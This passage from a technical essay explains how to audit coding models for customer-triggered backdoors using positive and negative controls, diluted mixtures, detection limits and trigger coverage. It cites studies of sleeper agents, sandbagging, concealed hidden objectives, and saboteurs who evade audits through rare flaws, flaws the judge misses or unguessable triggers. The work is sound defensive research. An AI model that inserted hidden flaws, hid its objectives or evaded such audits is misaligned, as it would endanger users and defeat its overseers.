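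Third, a positive control makes an audit look better than it is when the auditor already knows what the backdoor does. An auditor who has read about BadSeek will include web pages among the tasks and check for unfamiliar scripts. With the Linux kernel models, the auditor will ask for kernel repairs. The audit then catches the control because the auditor knew what to test, which the auditor of an unknown model doesn't.

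A strong control is still worth running first. If the audit software dropped the system prompt, or the judge gave every program the same grade, an obvious backdoor would expose the mistake within a few dozen completions. After that, the auditor needs controls about as weak as the smallest effect they claim to detect.

### Choosing a control that resembles the suspected sabotage

A control is best made from the audited model itself, because any other model has its own baseline flaw rate, refusal habits and coding style, all of which affect the number of completions an audit needs. Making one is affordable for a small model. Mada spent about $30 on computing, and training took between 14 minutes and a few hours. Hirundo, which retrained Qwen3-Coder anyway, could have made a second version with a planted gap between two contractors and checked whether its 190 apps per customer were enough to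 detect it.

DeepSeek-R1 is much larger and more expensive to retrain, so an auditor might use a smaller stand-in. Evidence is mixed on whether size affects how easily a model can be compromised. Digital Trends reports that larger models were easier to compromise in Paxton-Fear's experiments. Anthropic found that a fixed number of poisoned documents worked almost equally well in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic's trigger disrupted the model's text, not the security of its code. Neither result shows whether a subtle rise in ordinary flaws would look the same in a small model as in R1.

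The inserted flaw should be the kind the auditor fears. A backdoor that prints "Hacked" tests whether anyone reads the output, but not whether the judge can recognize a missing permission check or a software package name with one wrong letter. The BadSeek post gives the misspelled name as an example of a backdoor that reviewers could overlook. A coding agent also runs commands, so the harm may not be in the code it writes. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses poisoned models that hijack such agents and cause malicious commands to run. A judge that scored only the code would pass an agent that ran a malicious command but delivered clean code.

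Human judges also need positive controls. In *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026), participants with experience in programming and cybersecurity worked with code from a compromised ChatGPT setup. In one version of the attack, 7 of 8 participants missed the inserted flaws, and in the other, 10 of 13 did. Across both versions, 4 of 21 participants (19 percent) noticed the flaws, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 42 percent. They took part as users, so a reviewer looking for one named weakness would probably do better.

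Ryu and colleagues showed that hidden instructions or a malicious browser extension could insert 13 types of flaw without any model being retrained. For a quick control, an auditor can instruct an ordinary model to include a particular flaw for one customer and hide that instruction from the judge. This tests the judge and the statistics in an afternoon, but not whether the list of conditions would have included an unknown trigger, because the auditor wrote the instruction and already knows the trigger.

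The trigger should also be as broad or narrow as the suspected one. A control for CrowdStrike's theory, in which R1 associates political topics with negative traits, would write somewhat worse code for a whole group of related customers and on many kinds of task. A control for deliberate sabotage might target one customer and one kind of program. Pooling conditions makes the first control easier to detect but would hide the second, so detecting one doesn't show that an audit can detect the other.

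Another mismatch remains whatever the trigger, because controls come from short, narrow training on the unwanted behavior. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) warns that such training may leave clearer traces inside a model than a behavior that emerges more diffusely would. This matters most for methods that inspect a model's internals. It may matter less for an audit that only counts flaws, but the planted behavior could still be more consistent across tasks than an accidental one, and so easier to detect with 50 tasks.

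### Auditors who don't know which model is backdoored

To test how an audit performs when the auditor doesn't know the trigger, someone else has to prepare the models and keep the answers secret. Researchers have done this for other hidden behaviors, but not for coding flaws that depend on the customer.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three succeeded. A success rate of 3 in 4 has a 95 percent confidence interval from 19 to 99 percent, so the exercise shows that such an audit can work but gives almost no idea how often it does.

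*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also included harmless models. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. One team prepared the models, and the other had to find out which were underperforming and on which tests. The sandbagging models performed normally if the prompt contained a password, so the organizers could verify what each model could really do.

The first round used five simple models, two of which were sandbagging. The detecting team mostly succeeded by reading transcripts and trying prompts, but it missed one of the two sandbaggers. Catching one is weak evidence of skill, since a team that named two of the five models at random would catch at least one sandbagger 70 percent of the time. Against harder models, methods that relied only on the models' output missed sandbagging and also raised many false alarms, which were noticeable only because the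 game included harmless models.

*AuditBench* replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which allowed the exercise to be repeated thousands of times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of 14 hidden behaviors into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behavior. It succeeded if a language model judged any of the guesses correct. The agent had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

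The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having a second model write many varied opening texts for the audited model to continue. The training method mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time with the easiest kind of model and 22.2 percent with the hardest. On the hardest kind, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

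So the same auditor, looking for the same 14 behaviors, could have reported a success rate of about one half or about one fifth, depending on how the controls were built. Part of the difference came from training the models not to disclose their behavior. Before that training, they often disclosed it when asked. BadSeek also reveals its hidden instruction when asked, according to its maker, who says this would be easy to train away. Such disclosure doesn't affect an audit that only counts flaws in programs, but it would inflate the success rate of any audit that includes interviews with the model.

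One of the 14 behaviors is triggered by the user's identity, which closely resembles what CrowdStrike was looking for. The model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this behavior through ordinary chat. When the agent could also have the audited model write messages from imagined users, some of those users claimed to work for Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor could use the same method to find more customers to include in a sampling audit, although it may work only when the training data contained messages from such users.

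Another comparison in *AuditBench* shows why one control isn't enough. A tool that ran prewritten test scenarios helped the agent find a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without the tool. But with the same tool, the agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare 37 times, down from 60. Someone who tested the tool on only one of these behaviors would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

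*AuditBench* can't show how often its agent would report a hidden behavior in a harmless model, because all 56 models have one. This is a concern because an agent allowed ten guesses will be right more often than an agent allowed one, for the same reason that 120 comparisons produce more false alarms than one.

A blind test of a sampling audit would need both backdoored and clean models. A colleague could prepare 20 versions of the audited model, ten with a backdoor trigger and ten with the same amount of training on harmless code, so that signs of retraining would not reveal which were backdoored. The auditor would fix the conditions, the judge and the significance threshold beforehand, then run the same audit on each version.

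Twenty models give only rough estimates of an audit's error rates. If the auditor caught eight of the ten backdoored versions, the 95 percent interval for the detection rate would run from 44 to 97 percent. If the auditor flagged none of the ten harmless versions, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 26 percent. At CrowdStrike's sample size, the exercise would take 605,000 completions. An auditor can avoid most of the completions needed for the harmless models by repeatedly comparing two sets of baseline completions from one unchanged model, since any difference the audit flags between them is a false alarm. No similar shortcut exists for the backdoored models, because sampling the same one again only retests the same trigger.

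## Using control models to estimate what an audit would miss

Catching a strong control shows that an audit works, but not how weak a trigger has to be before the audit misses it. An auditor can estimate that by mixing the strong control's output with clean output, instead of training a series of weaker controls.

Suppose a hospital group wants to use an open coding model and hires an auditor. The auditor writes 500 coding tasks and lists 20 customer descriptions that might act as a trigger. The model does every task once under each description and four times with no description, for a total of 12,000 completions. The judge flags 19 percent of the baseline completions, and no condition differs significantly from the baseline after a Bonferroni correction. The hospital group now wants to know what sabotage this clean result rules out. (The audit is invented, and the unsourced calculations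 in this section are own arithmetic.)

### Diluting a control

The auditor trains a copy of the model to insert flaws for one customer, then checks that it does. Such models often fail this check. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from AuditBench, the collection that Sheshadri and colleagues released. To pass, a model had to show its planted behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. The 95 percent interval for the difference between its rate and an ordinary model's also had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 passed. In the hospital audit, the judge flags 60 of 100 triggered completions from the control and 19 of 100 clean ones. The gap is 41 points, with an interval from 29 to 53, so this control would pass.

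If a share $\lambda$ of a condition's completions comes from the triggered control and the rest are clean, the expected vulnerability rate is

$$p(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\times 0.19 + \lambda \times 0.60 = 0.19 + 0.41\lambda$$

A 10 percent mixture gives a rate of 23.1 percent. By the two-rate formula, a single comparison needs about 1,550 completions per condition to detect that rise with 80 percent power, and about 5,980 to detect the rise from a 5 percent mixture.

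The clean completions should also come from the control model, with its trigger absent, so that any other changes training may have made to the code it writes affect both sides of the comparison equally.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, use the same kind of mixture in audits that check whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. They combine known shares of seen and unseen questions and ask how many an auditor has to test. Their planning formula for a one-sided test is

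$$m \approx \left(\frac{z_{1-\tau}+z_{1-\beta}}{\alpha\, e}\right)^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of seen questions, $\tau$ the significance level and $1-\beta$ the power. The *efficacy* $e$ is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. In the hospital audit, $e$ is 0.41/√(0.19 × 0.81), or 1.05. A 10 percent mixture would then take about 570 completions if the auditor knew the baseline exactly and tested only for a rise at the 5 percent level. A judge with half the efficacy would need four times as many.

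The formula gives only a first estimate. Shihab and colleagues found that efficacy predicted the shape of the power curves well, but the recommended sample sizes were wrong in all nine setups that had passed their validity checks. The formula relies on a normal approximation that is inaccurate for small samples. Simulating the actual test fixed the problem, though the resulting sample sizes were somewhat conservative.

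### Reading off a detection limit

The hospital's auditor can simulate the whole audit in the same way, using completions that the judge has already labeled:

- Pick one of the 20 conditions. For each of its 500 tasks, use a triggered completion with probability $\lambda$ and a clean one otherwise.
- Draw clean completions for the other 19 conditions and for the baseline.
- Run the full analysis, including the Bonferroni correction, and record whether it flags the mixed condition.
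- Repeat this 1,000 times for each value of $\lambda$.

With 1,000 repeats, a detection rate near 80 percent is accurate to about 2.5 percentage points. The pool of completions should be large, though, because redrawing from only five per task understates the random variation within tasks by about a fifth.

The table gives the detection rates that a normal approximation predicts. The approximation treats completions as independent, so it leaves out the gain in power from posing the same tasks in every condition, which a simulation would include.

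| Share from the triggered control | Vulnerability rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.1% | 3% |
| 10% | 23.1% | 18% |
| 15% | 25.2% | 51% |
| 20% | 27.2% | 83% |
| 25% | 29.3% | 97% |
| 30% | 31.3% | over 99% |

The detection rate reaches 80 percent at a mixture of about 19 percent, which is this audit's *detection limit*. The audit would probably catch a 20 percent mixture, which matches the rate CrowdStrike reported for Tibet, but it would miss a 10 percent mixture about four times in five.

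Medical laboratories find their detection limits similarly, by adding known amounts of a substance to samples that contain none. *Analytical Performance and Clinical Evaluation of a Fully Automated Multiplex RT-qPCR Platform* describes this for a test for germs in spinal fluid. The laboratory spiked clean fluid at five concentrations, tested each 24 times, and fitted a curve to find the concentration that the test detects 95 percent of the time. By that stricter standard, the hospital audit's limit would be a mixture of about 24 percent. *Prevalence and detection of low-allele-fraction variants in clinical cancer samples* is even closer to the auditor's method, because it describes mixing DNA from ten known cell lines to find the smallest fraction that sequencing can reliably detect.

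Chemists have also had trouble with the term "detection limit". The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Detection and Quantification Capabilities* (2015), which gives guidance on measuring radioactivity, separates two quantities. The *critical value* is the threshold a measurement must exceed to count as a detection. The *minimum detectable concentration* is the true concentration at which measurements exceed that threshold with a stated probability. In the hospital audit, the critical value is a measured rise of about 6.1 points, while the detection limit is a true rise of about 7.9. A measured rise of 7 points is therefore significant even though it is below the detection limit.

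A different EPA standard, the "method detection limit", is essentially the first quantity, although its name suggests the second, as the US Army Corps of Engineers points out (USACE 2008). An auditor who called 6.1 points the detection limit would lead a customer to believe that the audit can reliably detect a rise it misses about half the time.

### What a mixture cannot imitate

Every sabotaged program in the mixture is as easy to recognize as the control's. Suppose a real trigger puts a subtle flaw into every program, and the judge notices it in one in ten of the programs it would otherwise pass. The measured rate is then 27.1 percent, almost the same as for a 20 percent mixture, but every program the customer receives is compromised. The claim "Detects sabotage in 19 percent of programs" is therefore true only for flaws as visible as the control's.

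Laboratories have the same problem with artificial samples. *Harmonising ctDNA Measurement in Haematological Malignancies* (Shibeeb, 2026) reviews blood tests for fragments of tumor DNA. Laboratories often check these tests with mechanically cut DNA, which can pass the later steps without showing how much natural DNA the earlier steps lose. Shibeeb warns that controls that behave differently from patient samples can distort detection limits and make a test look better than it is. The equivalent check for a code audit is to have the judge grade subtle flaws written by security experts and compare its hit rate on those flaws with its hit rate on the control.

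Mixing also spreads sabotage evenly over the tasks, while a real trigger might affect only login code. If 10 of the 500 tasks involve logins, replacing all 10 completions with triggered ones raises the overall rate by only about 0.8 points. The auditor can simulate a narrow trigger by replacing completions in one category at a time. The audit will usually have no useful power against such a trigger unless it includes many more tasks of that kind.

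A mixture doesn't show what weaker training would do, either. Shihab and colleagues note that their own mixtures measure the power of an audit, not the effect of exposing a model to more or fewer test questions. A model trained on a tenth as much poisoned code might insert different flaws, or none, rather than the control's flaws one time in ten.

### Measuring the real false-alarm rate

The detection limit above assumes that harmless conditions raise false alarms as rarely as the theory predicts. Negative controls test that assumption. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a screen for drugs that stop bacteria from forming a protective film. One sample gets an antibiotic known to work and another gets nothing. If the film fails to grow in the untreated sample, the results for the new drugs may be unreliable.

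The simplest negative control in a code audit uses the baseline itself. The auditor randomly picks one of the four baseline completions for each of the 500 tasks, treats those 500 completions as a made-up condition, and compares them with the other 1,500. Repeating this many times shows whether the software and the statistical test behave as they should. It can also show that a test is too strict. If the intraclass correlation between completions of a task is 0.5, a test that ignores the shared tasks and has a nominal false alarm rate of 5 percent will have an actual rate of only about 0.6 percent. The auditor could then switch to a test that compares completions within each task, which would increase power without requiring more data.

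The auditor needs neutral conditions to see what happens when a prompt contains extra words, because splitting the baseline can't show this. Booz Allen included four neutral conditions, among them a football fan club, but published no results for them, so readers can't compare its headline rise of 130 percent with the changes for the harmless customers.

Suppose the hospital's auditor tests 40 harmless descriptions with 500 completions each. The measured rises average zero but have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, while sampling error alone would give 1.96. Differences in harmless wording must account for the rest, √(2.8² − 1.96²), or about 2 points. With that much extra variation, about half of audits with 20 harmless conditions would raise at least one false alarm, instead of the 5 percent that the Bonferroni correction is meant to allow. More completions would increase the false alarm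 rate, because small but real differences between harmless phrases would become statistically significant.

The auditor can correct for the extra variation. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guide for medical researchers, describe a method that fits a normal distribution to the results of many negative controls and tests new results against it. If the controls have an average effect $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ beyond sampling error, a measured rise $d$ with standard error $\mathrm{SE}$ has

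$$z = \frac{d-\mu}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+s^2}}$$

A measured rise of 8 points in the hospital audit has $z$ = 4.0 before this correction and 2.8 after it. The p-value rises from 0.00008 to 0.005, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. The correction also raises the smallest detectable mixture from about 19 percent to about 27 percent. Bots and colleagues likewise warn that the method reduces false alarms but causes more misses.

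EPA made a similar change to its method detection limit in 2016. Laboratories had calculated the limit only from spiked samples. According to EPA's *Method Detection Limit*, they now also calculate one from blanks (samples without the substance) and use the higher of the two. EPA added blanks because contamination matters more as instruments become more sensitive. It also requires samples from throughout the year, because many laboratories had been measuring their limits just after servicing the instrument. An auditor who tests a model through a company's online service should similarly spread the controls over the whole audit, in case the company changes the model.

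Measuring the spread with the 40 neutral conditions takes 20,000 completions, more than the audit itself. Bots and colleagues report that the studies that introduced the method used 37 to 67 controls. Booz Allen's four controls would estimate the spread with a typical error of about 40 percent.

The neutral conditions also have to resemble the suspect ones. Bots and colleagues recommend negative controls that share the main study's likely sources of bias. A football fan site is a poor match for a hospital, because the word "hospital" may lead the model to write longer programs that handle patient records and have more places for a flaw. A better control is a hospital in a country that no saboteur is likely to target.

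A harmlessly fine-tuned model can serve as a control for another source of false alarms. Retraining a model on ordinary hospital software may change how it responds to the word "hospital" without any sabotage. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports this problem in a method that looks for triggers in a model's weights without running it. An early version flagged two of six clean models whose training settings differed from those of the reference models. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes, the method flagged none of the six, but that result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39 percent.

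Negative controls can't reveal every problem with an audit. A judge that passes every program raises no false alarms, but it also misses every inserted vulnerability. Bots and colleagues note that negative controls are sometimes poor at detecting errors that hide real effects, and suggest using positive controls to detect them.

### How many controls are enough

The 1,000 simulated audits give a precise detection rate for one control. The auditor can conclude little from them about backdoors with other triggers and flaws, because the number of different controls limits such conclusions.

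The calculation behind the rule of three works here too. If the audit catches all $n$ randomly chosen backdoors of some kind, solving $q^n = 0.05$ for $q$ gives a 95 percent lower confidence bound on its detection rate for that kind. For ten out of ten, the bound is $0.05^{1/10}$, or 74 percent. Showing a detection rate of at least 95 percent with the same confidence takes 59 out of 59, or 92 out of 93 if the audit misses one.

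Khilar reports that an earlier method, which runs the suspect model, detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents (88 percent) without a false positive. That result supports a true detection rate above about 76 percent. A result of ten out of ten supports a slightly lower minimum, even though the observed rate is higher.

The calculation for records with misses uses the exact binomial method of Clopper and Pearson, which laboratories also use. *Development and Validation of an RT-Droplet Digital PCR Assay* applies it to a test for a livestock virus, with 25 repeats at each of seven concentrations. The study sets its detection limit at the lowest concentration with at least 95 percent positive results. A concentration with 24 positives in 25 repeats qualifies, but that result only supports a true detection rate of at least about 82 percent.

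Mixing reduces the number of completions needed for 59 controls because the auditor can reuse the clean ones. Each new control has to supply only its 500 triggered completions, plus a smaller sample to check that it behaves normally without the trigger. All 59 controls together need about 30,000 triggered completions, compared with 708,000 for running the full audit on each.

The controls must differ in ways that could affect whether the audit detects them. Fifty-nine copies of one backdoor with different customer names mostly retest the same flaw, so the results would support a 95 percent detection rate only for that flaw.

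### Whether the trigger is on the list

So far every simulation has put the trigger in one of the 20 tested conditions. For an unknown model, the auditor has to guess. *Coverage* is the chance that the real trigger is among the conditions tested, and the audit's overall chance of catching a backdoor is roughly

$$\text{coverage} \times \text{power}$$

With 30 percent coverage and 80 percent power, the audit catches 24 percent of such backdoors. The table shows the results for 1,000 models if 10 percent have a backdoor and the audit has a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

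| Models | Flagged | Clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 backdoored, trigger on the list | 24 | 6 |
| 70 backdoored, trigger not on the list | 3.5 | 66.5 |
| 900 harmless | 45 | 855 |

Of the 927.5 models with a clean result, 72.5 have a backdoor, or 7.8 percent. The hospital group started with an estimated 10 percent chance that its model had a backdoor, and the clean audit lowered that to about 8 percent. An alarm would have changed the estimate more, raising it to 38 percent, but even then the model would probably not have a backdoor.

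More power barely helps here. A clean result from the original audit lowers the suspicion to 7.8 percent. If the audit never missed a trigger on its list, a clean result would lower it to 7.2 percent. Repeating the whole audit with new completions but the same list would lower it to 7.3 percent after a second clean result. Doubling the coverage to 60 percent at the original power would lower it to 5.5 percent.

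An auditor with a fixed budget can trade power for coverage. The hospital's auditor could test 40 descriptions with 250 completions each instead of 20 with 500. With the same correction for harmless variation as before, power to detect sabotage at the detection limit of 27 percent would fall from 80 to about 54 percent. If the longer list raised coverage from 30 to 50 percent, the audit would catch 27 percent of such backdoors instead of 24. For stronger sabotage, equivalent to a 40 percent mixture, it would catch 46 percent instead of 30. For the weaker sabotage, the longer list is worse if the extra descriptions are poor guesses and coverage rises to less than about 45 percent.

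Coverage is much harder to estimate than power. One approach is to ask security experts who haven't seen the auditor's list of conditions to write down the triggers they would use. If 30 of 100 suggestions match the list, the coverage of such suggestions is 30 percent, with an interval from 21 to 40 percent. But the experts may think alike. A saboteur who has read the list can also choose a trigger that isn't on it, so the auditor should keep the list secret until the audit is over.

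For arbitrary phrases, coverage is practically zero. One of Khilar's examples uses the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which nobody would guess. That model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, or fragments of text, which allows about 2.4 billion phrases of just two tokens. Guessing works better when the saboteur wants the trigger to occur naturally in the victim's prompts, because the trigger then has to be something the victim would plausibly write, such as the name of the hospital or its country.

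### A saboteur who avoids the controls

The main objection to this approach is that a real adversary's backdoor may resemble none of the controls, and there is good evidence for that concern. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors that had done well on standard collections of backdoored models and found that they did much worse when the backdoor came from unusually aggressive or cautious training. The training method mattered in AuditBench too, where behaviors learned from demonstrations were harder to uncover than those learned from synthetic documents.

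Khilar's results show that a method can succeed on every ordinary backdoor tested and still miss triggers hidden by attackers who know how it works. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two families of models, which supports a success rate above 81 percent for backdoors of that kind. Khilar then built attackers who knew how the method worked, and some of them hid the trigger from it without making the backdoor less effective.

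Controls bound an audit's performance only for the kinds of backdoor that the auditor tried, so most of the objection stands. They are still useful because a missed control reveals a weakness in the audit, whatever the adversary does. The audit will also miss a real backdoor that behaves the same way, and a customer should know that before relying on a clean result.

A sampling audit only counts flagged programs, so a saboteur can evade it only by inserting flaws less often, choosing flaws that the judge misses, or using a trigger outside the tested conditions and tasks. Inserting flaws less often does less damage, so the detection limit still restricts that kind of sabotage. The saboteur gives up little by using the other two methods, which makes the judge and the list of conditions the weakest parts of the audit.

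The auditor should ask a second team, with full knowledge of the procedure, to build control models that evade it. The results for each kind of control should be kept separate. Suppose an audit catches all ten obvious backdoors but only three of ten subtle ones. The combined rate of 65 percent estimates the chance of catching a saboteur who picks between the two kinds at random. A saboteur who knows about the audit will choose a subtle backdoor, for which the observed detection rate is 30 percent.

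### What an audit should report

Shihab and colleagues argue that a negative result can be interpreted only alongside the power and validity checks behind it. Sampling audits of code have no such reporting standard, but the following checklist would let a reader repeat the calculations in this section. The right-hand column shows the entries for the hospital audit, assuming the auditor then built ten different controls and caught all ten undiluted.

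| What to report | The hospital audit |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and dates | Exact weights, temperature, and first and last day of sampling |
| Every prompt and task | 20 customer descriptions, 40 neutral ones and 500 tasks, published after the audit |
| Completions requested, refused, broken and scored | 500 per condition and 2,000 at baseline, all scored |
| Counts and intervals for every condition | Baseline: 380 of 2,000 flagged, or 19.0 percent (17.3 to 20.7) |
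| The judge's accuracy and what it saw | Error rates on programs from this audit; customer names removed |
| The plan and its date | Test, correction, stopping rule and exclusions, fixed before sampling |
| Negative controls | Harmless phrases vary by about 2 points beyond sampling error |
| Detection limit, with its power | A 27 percent mixture at 80 percent power, for flaws as visible as the control's |
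| Positive controls caught and missed, by kind | Ten of ten undiluted, which supports a rate above 74 percent |
| Estimated coverage and its basis | 30 percent, from triggers that outside experts suggested |
| Raw data | One row per completion, with task, condition and label |
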